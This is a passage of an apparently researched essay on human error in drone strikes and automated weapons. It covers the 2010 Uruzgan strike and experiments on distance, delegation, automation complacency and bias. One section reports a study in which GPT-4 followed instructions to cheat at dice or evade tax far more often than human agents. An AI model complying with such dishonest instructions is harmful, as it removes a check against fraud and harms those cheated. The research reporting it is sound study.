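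Shortly before five, an AC-130 gunship found vehicles with their headlights on, five or six kilometres away. Its infra-red sensors showed little more than warm shapes in the back. The controller immediately called the vehicles "bad", but admitted that the team still needed grounds to attack them. The Predator crew first saw them at 5.09. Three minutes later the controller radioed that the vehicles and everyone associated with them had to be destroyed. From the start, the Predator pilot reported "tactical movement", echoing a phrase the controller had just used. Tactical manoeuvring was one of the conditions for a pre-emptive strike.

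The crew watched closely, but the picture was poor. At night it was black and white, and the safety observer, a senior pilot who joined the crew near the end, compared the field of view to looking through a soda straw. The sensor operator kept the camera mainly on the leading pickup, whose passengers were all male. The women and children were in the other two vehicles. The crew argued at length about whether one of these was a Chevrolet, a jeep or a Ford. Gregory takes this as a sign that they recognised cars more easily than Afghans. They also searched constantly for weapons, and they and the analysts positively identified three, or possibly the same one three times, in a country where many people own a rifle.

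The captain commanding the ground force had no video feed because his team had left its receiver behind. The Predator crew did not know this. The captain depended on what the pilot told the controller.

### How the reports changed on the way

Video analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same feed and typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew's mission intelligence coordinator read their messages aloud, and the pilot chose what to pass on by radio. The table traces four of these messages.

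| Time | What the screeners reported | What the controller heard |
|---|---|---|
| 5.36–5.38 | One child, then two, near an SUV | "Two possible children", together with a possible rifle |
| 5.40 | A man helping a child into the SUV | "Potential use of human shields", after the crew saw what looked like a scuffle |
| 7.10 | The vehicles were leaving, and were too far away to be flanking the soldiers | Nothing |
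| After 7.30 | Two possible children, later revised to one adolescent | Two possible children, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The first report of a child annoyed the crew. The sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to identify children but not rifles. The pilot later told McHale that the crew added "possible" when it was unsure of a screener's call. The scuffle may have been the moment when the man helped the child, but the pilot reported human shields without asking the screeners. After 7.30 the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve, again without asking the screeners, who agreed only afterwards. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

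The report about the vehicles' direction was probably the most important. Shortly before seven, two fighter jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The pilot told the controller that the crew could not tell whether the vehicles were flanking the soldiers or leaving the area. Two minutes later the screeners gave their view, but the coordinator told them that the jets had merely spooked the vehicles, and the pilot never passed it on. By 8.06 the pilot was promising to report "as soon as" the vehicles turned back.

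The helicopter crews knew even less. In a radio message, their commander described 35 to 50 Taliban and trucks with heavy weapons, though nobody had identified any such weapons. According to an account quoted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), nobody had told the crews about adolescents or children.

### The decision to fire

The captain had the authority to order a strike against an imminent threat, but for hours he chose to wait and let the vehicles come closer, a restraint that McHale praised. At 7.44, his team intercepted another call for fighters to gather. His outposts reported women and children leaving their villages, which he took as a sign of an attack. An intelligence report, whose source is unknown, also described a northern group about to join fighters in the south. The captain concluded that the three vehicles were encircling his men.

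His headquarters in Kandahar could have corrected him, but the officer on duty overnight had been in the post for three weeks and did not wake any of the senior staff. Soon after eight, a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, read the screeners' messages, asked how far the vehicles were from the soldiers, and advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike. At 8.20 Colonel Gus Benton, one level up in the chain of command at Bagram, phoned to press for one. Benton believed that the vehicles were approaching Khod, and later admitted that he had missed the direction indicator on the screen. The commander in Kandahar instead arranged for other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the captain on the ground did not know about this plan.

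The captain insisted that he had told Kandahar he was about to clear the attack. The investigators could not verify this because the log they received ended about two hours before the strike. They calculated that the vehicles were then about 15 kilometres from Khod, nearly three times as far as when the gunship found them. Estimates for the drive back ranged from 15 to 20 minutes, given by the captain, to three hours, given by a helicopter pilot.

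The captain therefore made the decision without being able to see the vehicles. Earlier, the Predator pilot had wondered how the presence of children would affect the rules for a strike, but was not much worried "from our standpoint", since the judgement belonged to the captain. This was accurate under the rules, but it also looks like what Bandura called displacement of responsibility, because the captain relied on reports from the crew, who could see the vehicles.

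### The dead, and what McHale concluded

The helicopters fired at 8.46. The sociologist Alexander Holder writes in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* that someone reported women near the wreckage within six minutes, and children within 25. Searchers found no weapons.

The number of dead is still uncertain. Most early press reports gave 27, and some estimates went up to 33. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 killed and 12 injured, but Holder reports that the military investigations found up to 16 killed. The Army paid $5,000 in compensation for each of 23 deaths, so 23 seems the best-supported figure.

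McHale named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the captain's decision and poorly defined terms. He found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement but went against the intent of a directive that General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, had issued the year before to reduce civilian deaths. In *Compliance Trap*, Holder (2022) uses the case to question the assumption that protecting civilians depends mainly on getting armed forces to break the law less often.

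According to the published summary of McHale's findings, quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles carried civilians. McHale considered their reporting inaccurate and unprofessional, and blamed a desire to use force and a "Top Gun" mentality. One investigator counted 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew seemed set on confirming the target, and 13 in which they modified the screeners' assessments to fit.

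Brigadier General Robert Otto, who then investigated the crew for the Air Force, disagreed. He conceded that "faulty communications clouded the picture" but found no inappropriate bias towards shooting and considered the crew otherwise professional. The commander of the crew's own wing had ordered this second investigation. The Air Force released only five of its 38 pages, so outsiders cannot check most of Otto's reasoning.

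### Hindsight and the transcript

The investigators all knew how the strike had ended, and one told the crew's squadron commander that they were watching "this movie from the end back". Officers in Kabul who saw the video after the strike told a newspaper that women and probably children were plainly visible. Gregory doubts this because the officers may already have known who was in the vehicles, and the screeners had reported no women while watching live. It would be unfair to blame the crew for missing the women.

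The screeners reported children three hours before the strike, and more than an hour and a half before it they wrote that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking anyone, so hindsight does not explain these assessments. They saw the same feed as the crew, in somewhat worse quality. The doubts of Cowan, the lawyer, are weaker evidence, because Cowan described them to investigators afterwards and also testified that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout.

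The transcript can be misleading. Holder points out that it combines the crew's intercom with their radio, so readers see everything the crew said to each other but only what others said to them. Nobody published the private conversations of the captain's team or of the officers in Kandahar. Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain* quotes the sensor operator telling the coordinator, a minute before the strike, "Remember, Killchain!", and presents this as a reminder to focus on the business at hand. The safety observer had explained to McHale's team that crews typed "kill chain" into the chat room to keep irrelevant messages out, so a remark that sounded bloodthirsty was an instruction about the chat room. The file also contains no interview with either of the two sensor operators on duty that night or with the coordinator, who made some of the remarks that critics quote most.

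The squadron commander argued that the crew's coarse talk had stayed on the intercom and never affected the pilot's radio calls. Those calls are a better basis for judging the crew than the swearing. On that basis the crew did better than their reputation suggests, since the pilot twice reported possible children and at first admitted not knowing where the vehicles were going. But the pilot also reported human shields on very thin evidence and did not pass on the screeners' view on flanking.

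### Engagement with the soldiers

McHale attributed the crew's errors to their eagerness to shoot, and the transcript contains many signs of it. When the vehicles were fording a river, the pilot hoped that the people in them would drown. But the pilot also described being "in that situation along with" the soldiers and trying to support them. Asked about the flanking question, the pilot said that continuing to treat the vehicles as a threat was "the most conservative call". By "conservative" the pilot meant keeping the soldiers safe, while one of the investigators, a former brigade commander, took the word to mean not firing. Concern for the soldiers' safety was also among the strongest sources of emotion in Campo's study.

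Eagerness and protectiveness would have led to much the same reports, so we cannot tell from the transcript which mattered more. Either way, the crew were not detached. Gregory describes their closeness to the scene as asymmetric because they talked with the controller for hours, while the people in the vehicles were silent figures on a screen. The crew saw the kind of ordinary life that Coeckelbergh hoped would create empathy, including people praying at dawn and repairing a wheel. The sensor operator took the prayer as proof that they were Taliban. The main screener, who had less stake in the strike, also told McHale that it looked suspicious, because instructors had taught the screeners that fighters pray before an attack. A few hours may be too short to test Coeckelbergh's idea, but the case is evidence against simply assuming that emotionally engaged crews will hold back.

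Distance from the soldiers does not explain who held back. The screeners and the lawyer had doubts, and they were not in radio contact with the team. But Benton was also far away and pressed for a strike, while the captain waited for hours even though he thought his own life was in danger. The doubters had asked where the vehicles were and which way they were going, which a map could have shown, but Benton never looked at a map.

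### A baseline for automated systems

People, rather than software, chose the target, steered the aircraft, pointed the camera, interpreted the picture and gave the order. Their errors were in judgement and communication, and the crew did not miss the children through boredom. An early guess shaped how people interpreted everything that followed, and many reviewers failed to correct it, as later happened with a false premise before the strike on a school at Minab. Automated systems should be compared with this record rather than with a crew that sees everything and reports it faithfully. A program that sent the screeners' messages and the vehicles' position straight to the captain would have prevented two of the worst failures, but one that treated every group of adult men as a threat would have repeated the crew's mistake on every flight.

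One disaster cannot show how often such errors happen, and Campo's 22 crew members who held back from doubtful strikes show that direct control can also go well. A 2013 study by Larry Lewis, which Gregory cites, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by conventional aircraft. Human performance also depends on orders. In the year after McChrystal's directive, civilian deaths from air strikes by US and allied forces fell by more than a third. A machine that did better than the crews of early 2010 could therefore still do worse than human crews with stricter rules and headquarters staff who were awake.

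## Experiments on distance, delegation and willingness to harm

The Uruzgan file cannot show whether working through a screen made the crew more willing to see people die, because there is no way to observe the same crew in the same situation on the ground. Laboratory researchers can keep the task the same and change only how far a person is from the victim, or who carries out the act. But they cannot let anyone kill or seriously injure a person, so they use insects, mild electric shocks and small sums of money.

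### The ladybug machine

In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues at California State University, Northridge published what they called the first experimental evidence that remoteness can increase killing. They chose ladybugs because people like them and would probably hesitate to kill them. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) reports that the researchers told students they were testing a machine that could help produce dye or biological samples on an industrial scale. A conveyor belt carried the insects into a grinder. Each student had ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and had to kill at least two, supposedly to give the machine a proper test, but could stop at any point after that. The grinder was fake and no insects died.

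The study had 317 participants in three groups, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. One group sat two feet from the machine, and the other two saw and heard it over a video link. The researchers told one of the remote groups that the machine was in the same building and the other that it was across the country. Students beside the machine killed fewer ladybugs than students on the video link. The two remote groups did not differ significantly.

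That last comparison helps to separate physical distance from distance through a screen. Moving students from the machine to the video link changed both. Among students using the link, believing that the machine was in another state rather than the same building seems to have made little difference. If the same is true of drone crews, the thousands of miles between Nevada and Afghanistan matter less than what crews can't see through the camera. The experiment did not test delegation, because students in every group worked the controls themselves and decided how many insects to kill.

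In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same machine, comparing students in the same room as the machine with students in a different room. Rutchick was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent replication. Four students withdrew after hearing about the task or seeing the machine, and the researchers excluded ten more who did not believe the insects were dying. The table gives the averages for the remaining 205.

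| Measure | Same room | Different room |
|---|---|---|
| Ladybugs killed beyond the required two | 4.37 | 4.96 |
| Negative emotion, on a nine-point scale | 5.91 | 5.06 |
| Felt distance, on a nine-point scale | 4.17 | 5.12 |

The differences in emotion and felt distance were statistically significant, but the difference in killing was not. The earlier study had found a significant difference in killing but not in emotion. Katz and colleagues point out that each effect went in the same direction in both studies. They had recruited enough people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but the difference in killing was only 0.18. The study was therefore too small to rule out a weak effect on killing, and its results don't support a strong one.

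Katz and colleagues still argue that remoteness increases killing indirectly. In their statistical model, being in another room lowered negative emotion by 0.85 points, and each one-point drop went with 0.71 more kills. The product is about 0.6 extra kills, roughly the whole difference between the groups. But the students rated their feelings after finishing the task. Those who disliked it may have stopped early, as the model assumes, but those who had killed eight insects may also have played down how bad it felt, much as Bandura's theory would predict. The researchers assigned people to rooms at random but could not assign their emotions, and they accept that the order of events is unclear.

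The instruction to kill at least two insects may have weakened restraint in both groups. In an earlier bug-killing experiment, covered by the British Psychological Society, Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff found that killing escalates once people have started.

### Cummings's moral buffer

Mary Cummings argued that an interface can weaken a user's sense of responsibility as well as hide the victim. She applied this idea to the controls of highly autonomous weapons in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), and *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) extended the discussion to medicine. A moral buffer is the screen or automated recommendation that makes the mental process of moral disengagement easier. Designers therefore have some responsibility, because they can change the screen.

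The hypothesis leads to several predictions about interfaces:

- People will feel less accountable when a computer acts with a lot of independence and gives little feedback, because they start to treat it as an agent with a will of its own. Airline pilots already ask of their autopilot, "Why did it do that?"
- A tool that has usually been right will become the default. Hospitals use a system called APACHE to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, but an overworked doctor could come to feel that the computer had decided to end life support.
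- Cheerful or game-like features will make planning a strike feel less serious. Cummings's example is a military planning tool with a friendly cartoon dog as its help feature.
- Diffusion of responsibility, one of Bandura's mechanisms, will extend to the computer as if it were another member of the group.

Cummings used other people's research to argue for these predictions and did not test them. Some of the best evidence concerns accountability. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people in a flight simulation to justify their strategies and results. Those people made fewer automation bias errors and performed better overall. This suggests that people check more carefully when they feel more accountable, but it is not evidence that computers make them feel less accountable.

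Cummings relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s for evidence on the effect of distance. Volunteers in these experiments believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks. Cummings reports that 35 per cent refused to go on when the victim was in another room, and 70 per cent when the victim was in sight. In Milgram's account, the 70 per cent comes from a version in which volunteers had to hold the victim's hand on a shock plate. When the victim was only in the same room, 60 per cent refused. Closeness still had a large effect, but some of it came from touch, which a better drone camera could not restore.

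Virtual reality lets researchers study lethal choices about people without hurting anyone. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which people wore headsets at home and faced a runaway trolley that was about to kill several people. All of them favoured diverting it towards one person, but only 60 per cent favoured pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Pushing someone requires physical closeness, but it also uses the victim's body as a tool, which many people would object to at any distance. The participants also knew that nobody would die. These results are therefore weaker evidence about distance than the ladybug experiments, in which most people believed they were killing something.

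### Feeling like the cause

Cummings's argument depends on users feeling less like the cause of a result when the computer does more of the work. Psychologists call this feeling of causing an outcome the sense of agency. People asked about it directly may give the answer that makes them look best, so researchers often measure it indirectly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move, so researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

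Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure in a simple form of supervisory control. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at flying, watched an aircraft follow a route on a screen. Whenever another aircraft blocked the way, the system pointed it out, and either the participant or the computer had to change course. There were four conditions:

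1. The participant chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it.
2. The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it.
3. The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The computer did everything while the participant watched.

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between when the command was engaged and when a message showed whether it had worked. With each increase in automation, their estimates became longer and their ratings of how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre fell.

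An officer who approves a target that software has selected is in much the same position as participants in the third condition. Those participants had to press the same button as in the first two conditions before the aircraft would turn, but they felt less like the cause. Always requiring a human to press the button may therefore preserve only part of the feeling that comes with making a decision.

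The participants were right to give lower ratings because they had done less, whereas a moral buffer would make people feel less responsible than they are. Berberian and colleagues also did not ask about moral responsibility, and their experiment involved no harm. It is also unclear what the time estimates measure. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) cites experiments that found the same shortening of time without any intended action. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) describes evidence that the shortening depends on seeing a cause and an effect, whether or not anyone meant to act. If so, Berberian's participants saw a looser connection between the command and its result, which has little to do with conscience.

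### Giving orders and passing them on

The psychologist Emilie Caspar has used the same measure in experiments where people really hurt each other. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key to give the victim a painful shock and earn five euro cents. In one condition, the agent chose freely for 60 rounds while the commander watched. In the other, the commander told the agent what to do each time, and both earned the money.

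Agents estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders' estimates hardly changed, at 475 milliseconds when they watched and 477 when they gave orders. By this measure, neither the commander nor the agent following her orders felt much like the cause of the shock. But when the researchers asked directly, commanders put their responsibility at 82 per cent, not significantly below the 89 per cent reported by agents who chose freely. Agents who followed orders put theirs at 41 per cent. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders gave the answer they knew they should give. But the commanders may have meant it, and judging the timing of someone else's key press may be a poor test of responsibility for an order.

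If a weaker sense of agency loosens restraint, people should order more shocks as commanders than they give as free agents. In this experiment they ordered only slightly more, 31.6 compared with 29.2. The women whose sense of agency fell most as commanders did not order the most extra shocks. In a second experiment, where commanders pressed a key instead of speaking, participants ordered fewer shocks than they gave, 31.3 compared with 36.3. Commanders ordered almost the same number in both experiments, but free agents gave more in the second. One possible reason is that these agents saw the commander's instruction on a screen before they chose, although they were free to ignore it.

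*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared giving orders to a human with giving orders to a machine. Participants watched the victim's hand on live video and ordered shocks, which either a human assistant or a mechanical device delivered by pressing a button. They ordered almost the same number through the device as through the human: 24.1 and 24.3 out of 60 in the first study, and 22.6 and 22.5 in the second. In the second study, participants felt more responsible when they used the device (86 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the human), possibly because a device cannot share the blame. The first study found no clear difference in felt responsibility.

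In a third condition, participants passed on the experimenter's orders to a human agent. Their responsibility ratings fell to about 56 per cent in both studies, although they could refuse, and ten people in each study withheld shocks the experimenter had ordered. Brain scans gave weaker evidence in the same direction. People who passed on orders showed less of a brain pattern linked to seeing others in pain than people in an earlier study who had freely chosen to give shocks themselves. Commanders did not differ clearly from either group on this measure.

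These results contradict the simplest version of the moral buffer, in which any machine between a person and a victim reduces responsibility. The device made no decisions, whereas Cummings was mainly concerned with computers that recommend what to do. People who passed on the experimenter's orders were closer to that situation, except that the instruction came from a human authority. Whether someone or something else has already made the choice therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine carries it out.

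### Cheating through a machine

Participants in the shock experiments had to order each shock explicitly, but people often give software much vaguer instructions. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied how this affects honesty in 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, published in *Nature* in 2025. In one task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more for higher numbers. Some reported the number themselves and others delegated the reporting to a computer. The figures below come from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

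| How people reported the die rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| They gave the computer a rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose whether to train the computer on data from an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player | About half |
| They set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

Honesty fell most when people's instructions to the computer had to be least explicit. To cheat by setting a rule, a person must tell the computer to report a two as a six, but a person setting a goal can ask for more profit without mentioning a false report. The seven-point scale may also account for part of the drop, because a setting near the middle can look like a fair compromise even though it still allows some cheating.

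The rules are better evidence that delegation itself matters, because people had to state the lie and the share who were honest still fell by about 20 percentage points. But the drop could also have occurred because a person can write a rule before seeing any roll, when the lie may feel hypothetical.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a large language model. The researchers found only some evidence that people intended more cheating when they used AI. As in Caspar's experiments with the mechanical device, replacing a human with a machine made less difference than one might expect. However, when instructions for the die task called for complete dishonesty, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, complied 93 per cent of the time. In a tax evasion game, the figures were 26 and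 61 per cent. Newer models may behave differently, but the result suggests a risk of delegation that does not depend on how the person giving the order feels. A human subordinate may refuse, as some of Campo's crew members did, and a more obedient machine is less likely to provide that check.

Like participants in the dice experiments, an officer who tells a system to find more targets, without naming anyone, gives a vague instruction and leaves the details to software. But cheating at dice brings a small private gain and harms nobody the participant can picture. Most soldiers gain nothing personally from a strike and may believe it is right, so they have less reason to hide their intentions from themselves. The dice experiments show how people can avoid admitting what they want, but researchers would need a separate test to find out whether officers do the same when lives are at stake.

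### From students to soldiers

Training can change the sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students who could give shocks freely or under orders. The students had the usual weaker sense of agency under orders, but the cadets' was already weak when they chose freely, and orders did not weaken it further. In a second study, 30 senior cadets showed the same pattern as the civilians, but 27 privates did not. Caspar and colleagues suggest that life under orders weakens the sense of agency and that officer training, which stresses accountability, can strengthen it again. They compared different people at each stage rather than following the same people over time. However, the junior cadets who later left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, so simple selection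 does not explain the seniors' results.

Whether this affects behaviour is less clear. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, told 53 officer cadets and 56 civilians that they were free to refuse orders to give shocks, and the cadets refused less often. But the civilians kept the five cents they earned for each shock, while the cadets had to give theirs to a charity or similar organisation, which may have made obeying easier for them to justify.

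Even trained participants in these experiments had a simpler task than a drone crew. They could show restraint just by doing less harm, whereas a crew has to tell a fighter from a farmer and may have good reason to fire at the fighter. The task did not divide the ladybugs into right and wrong targets, so the number killed does not measure whether distance makes people worse at telling targets apart. The participants also had no comrades to protect, unlike the crew over Uruzgan.

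The ladybug experiments also lasted only one session, and the screen showed a machine rather than a person's daily life. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a 2026 paper on people who work with drone swarms, argues that physical distance does not reliably create moral distance because detailed sensor displays can make operators feel closer to the people they watch. The diaries of American drone personnel support this, although Campo's interviewees denied any such attachment.

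None of these experiments varied distance and delegation together. To find out which matters more, researchers could ask trained operators to choose between legitimate and mistaken targets, and separately vary how much the operators see and how much of the choice the software makes. They would also need to count the mistaken targets that operators approve.

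## The 1993 complacency experiment and its successors

The people in those experiments had all the information they needed before they acted. Someone who supervises an automated weapon also has to notice when it goes wrong, and a strong conscience is of little help if they miss the failure. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the Second World War, when radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts and Norman Mackworth investigated the problem for the Royal Air Force. He had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial, once a second, for two hours. Now and then it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when it did. They missed about 15 per cent of these double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each half-hour after that.

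Researchers have since found this vigilance decrement in people watching for computer intrusions, running semi-automated trains and supervising industrial processes. But Mackworth's volunteers had no other work to do and no machine to help them monitor the dial. Supervisors of automated systems often do several jobs at once, alongside a computer that usually does its own part correctly. In the early 1990s Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America, in Washington, measured how that combination affects attention.

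### Three tasks and an imperfect computer

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, appear to describe the first in more detail. Twenty-four adults worked on a simplified flight simulation, with three tasks in separate windows of one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of its window. They moved fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level, while pumps occasionally stopped working. They also watched four gauges with a computer's help.

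Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it in four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The groups differed in how many faults the computer missed and in whether that number changed.

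| Group | Faults the computer caught, out of 16 | Faults left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate ten-minute blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

Each participant completed four half-hour sessions. The researchers told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer was handling the gauges. They also warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

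In the first ten minutes, people with constant and variable computers did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's failures they caught. From then on, those with the variable computer caught significantly more. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80 per cent, while those with a constant computer still caught a low proportion. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the computer stopped correcting faults. People who had worked with a constant computer then improved but did not catch up.

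The number of failures cannot explain the gap, because the two constant groups together had as many to find as the variable group. Both sets of people had also been good at spotting faults by hand before the computer took over. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. When a computer's reliability varies, people have to keep revising their view of it.

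It made no significant difference whether the constant computer caught 14 of 16 faults or nine. Taken at face value, this means that a consistent machine dulls people's attention as much when it misses nearly half of all faults as when it misses an eighth. But each of those groups had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

In the other experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them in the multitask experiment because they had other things to look at. This result is consistent with Mackworth's, because the sessions lasted only half an hour, which is about when his volunteers began to miss more. It doesn't show that someone could monitor a single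 screen as well for an eight-hour shift.

### Errors of omission and commission

The computer in the 1993 experiment could fail only by not acting. Software that gives advice can also recommend the wrong thing, so people can make two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not announce it. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it against other evidence, or even though other evidence contradicts it.

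*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both with 80 students on another simplified flight task. The students tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The researchers said that the gauges and the map were always right, but that the aid could be wrong. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction about another six. The averages in the table come from Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this series of experiments.

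| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid worked: correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that it did not announce: missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 with a false instruction: followed | 3.92 | Does not apply |
| All 100: correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its false instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

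Over the whole session, people did better with the aid, giving about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the other 12. The published abstract reports that people did better without the aid, which is true of the events on which it failed. The totals imply that people without the aid got all six of the misleading events right. On these averages, the aid would no longer have improved overall performance if it had failed on about a fifth of all events, assuming that people still relied on it to the same extent.

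The students estimated that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so their errors did not come from overrating it. They believed that it missed about one event in five, which gave them good reason to check the gauges. The students with the aid also reported as much effort as those without it and found the work just as difficult. People's stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how closely they watch it.

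Professional pilots made similar errors in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers reminded pilots before a simulated flight that an engine fire would show up on five indicators besides the warning display. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine when the display gave a false fire warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

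Skitka offered several explanations to Aviation Today. People take the route that needs the least thought, make less effort when they share a task, and tend to obey a computer as they would an authority. They also shift some responsibility onto the computer, as Cummings later argued about weapon controls. Any of these could have produced the errors recorded in the experiment with the 80 students, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

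### Where attention goes

Until 2010 most researchers treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Complacency was a failure to monitor, and automation bias was a mental shortcut in making decisions. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. When several tasks compete for a person's limited attention, the task that a machine already handles is the obvious one to neglect. Because failures are rare, this neglect usually does no harm, and each uneventful stretch makes the next check seem less worthwhile.

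Errors of omission fit this account easily, because a person who isn't looking at a gauge will not see it move. Errors of commission are harder to explain, since a false instruction at least tells people where to look. Skitka distinguished two possibilities. People may act on the instruction without looking for contradictory evidence, or they may see the contradiction and give more weight to the computer. Designers would need to know which it is, because putting the gauge beside the instruction should help people who never looked but would do little for those who looked and believed the computer anyway.

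A third possibility is that people falsely remember seeing evidence that supports the computer's message. Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked airline pilots how they had reached their decisions in a simulator, and some "remembered" expected signs that had never appeared. If the computer's message can cause such false memories, people's own statements that they checked are weak evidence that they did. An inquiry into a mistaken strike would have the same problem if it relied on an officer's memory of checking the screen.

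Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose a different explanation for the harm, which is that a person's total attention shrinks when there is too little to do. An underworked operator then has less attention available when something goes wrong. This could explain errors by people with only one quiet task, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in people handling several tasks. In the 1993 experiment, people with a single task monitored efficiently, which counts against underload as the explanation for the errors there. Underload may matter more over a long, empty shift. A drone crew can face both conditions in one day, with hours of circling followed by a few minutes in which the radio, the chat room and the camera all need attention.

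### Experts, practice and crews

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice with the same consistent machine gives people more evidence that they need not watch it. In the 1992 report, two hours of practice widened the gap between people whose computers had constant reliability and those whose computers had variable reliability. Kathleen Mosier has found experienced pilots more prone to errors of omission than less experienced ones.

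The review also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The conclusion about training is slightly too strong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone with two-person crews and trained some of them about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense, because an instruction on the screen can remind people of the warning from their training, but nothing reminds them when the computer misses an event.

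Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss what the aid had missed and to follow its false instructions. Armed forces often add a second reviewer to make a decision safer, but this works only if that person looks at the evidence separately.

Attempts to make people feel accountable have had mixed results. Students whom Skitka's group asked to justify their performance made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried something similar with airline pilots. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This is one of the few findings that link attention with feeling accountable, the two concerns about remote operators. It is only a correlation, which the researchers looked for after the main comparison showed no significant effect, and careful pilots may simply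 be more likely to report feeling accountable.

A more promising remedy is for the operator to take a task back from the machine from time to time, as Bainbridge suggested, since nobody would deliberately make a weapon less reliable to keep its operator alert. In another experiment in the same 1992 report, participants did all three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one to the computer for ten, and then took it back. The help improved their performance on some of the other tasks, and they took back control without any significant loss of skill. But while the computer had the task, they supervised it poorly. When asked afterwards about small irregularities in its work, they reported between a quarter and a half of them, depending on the task.

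### More automation and worse recovery

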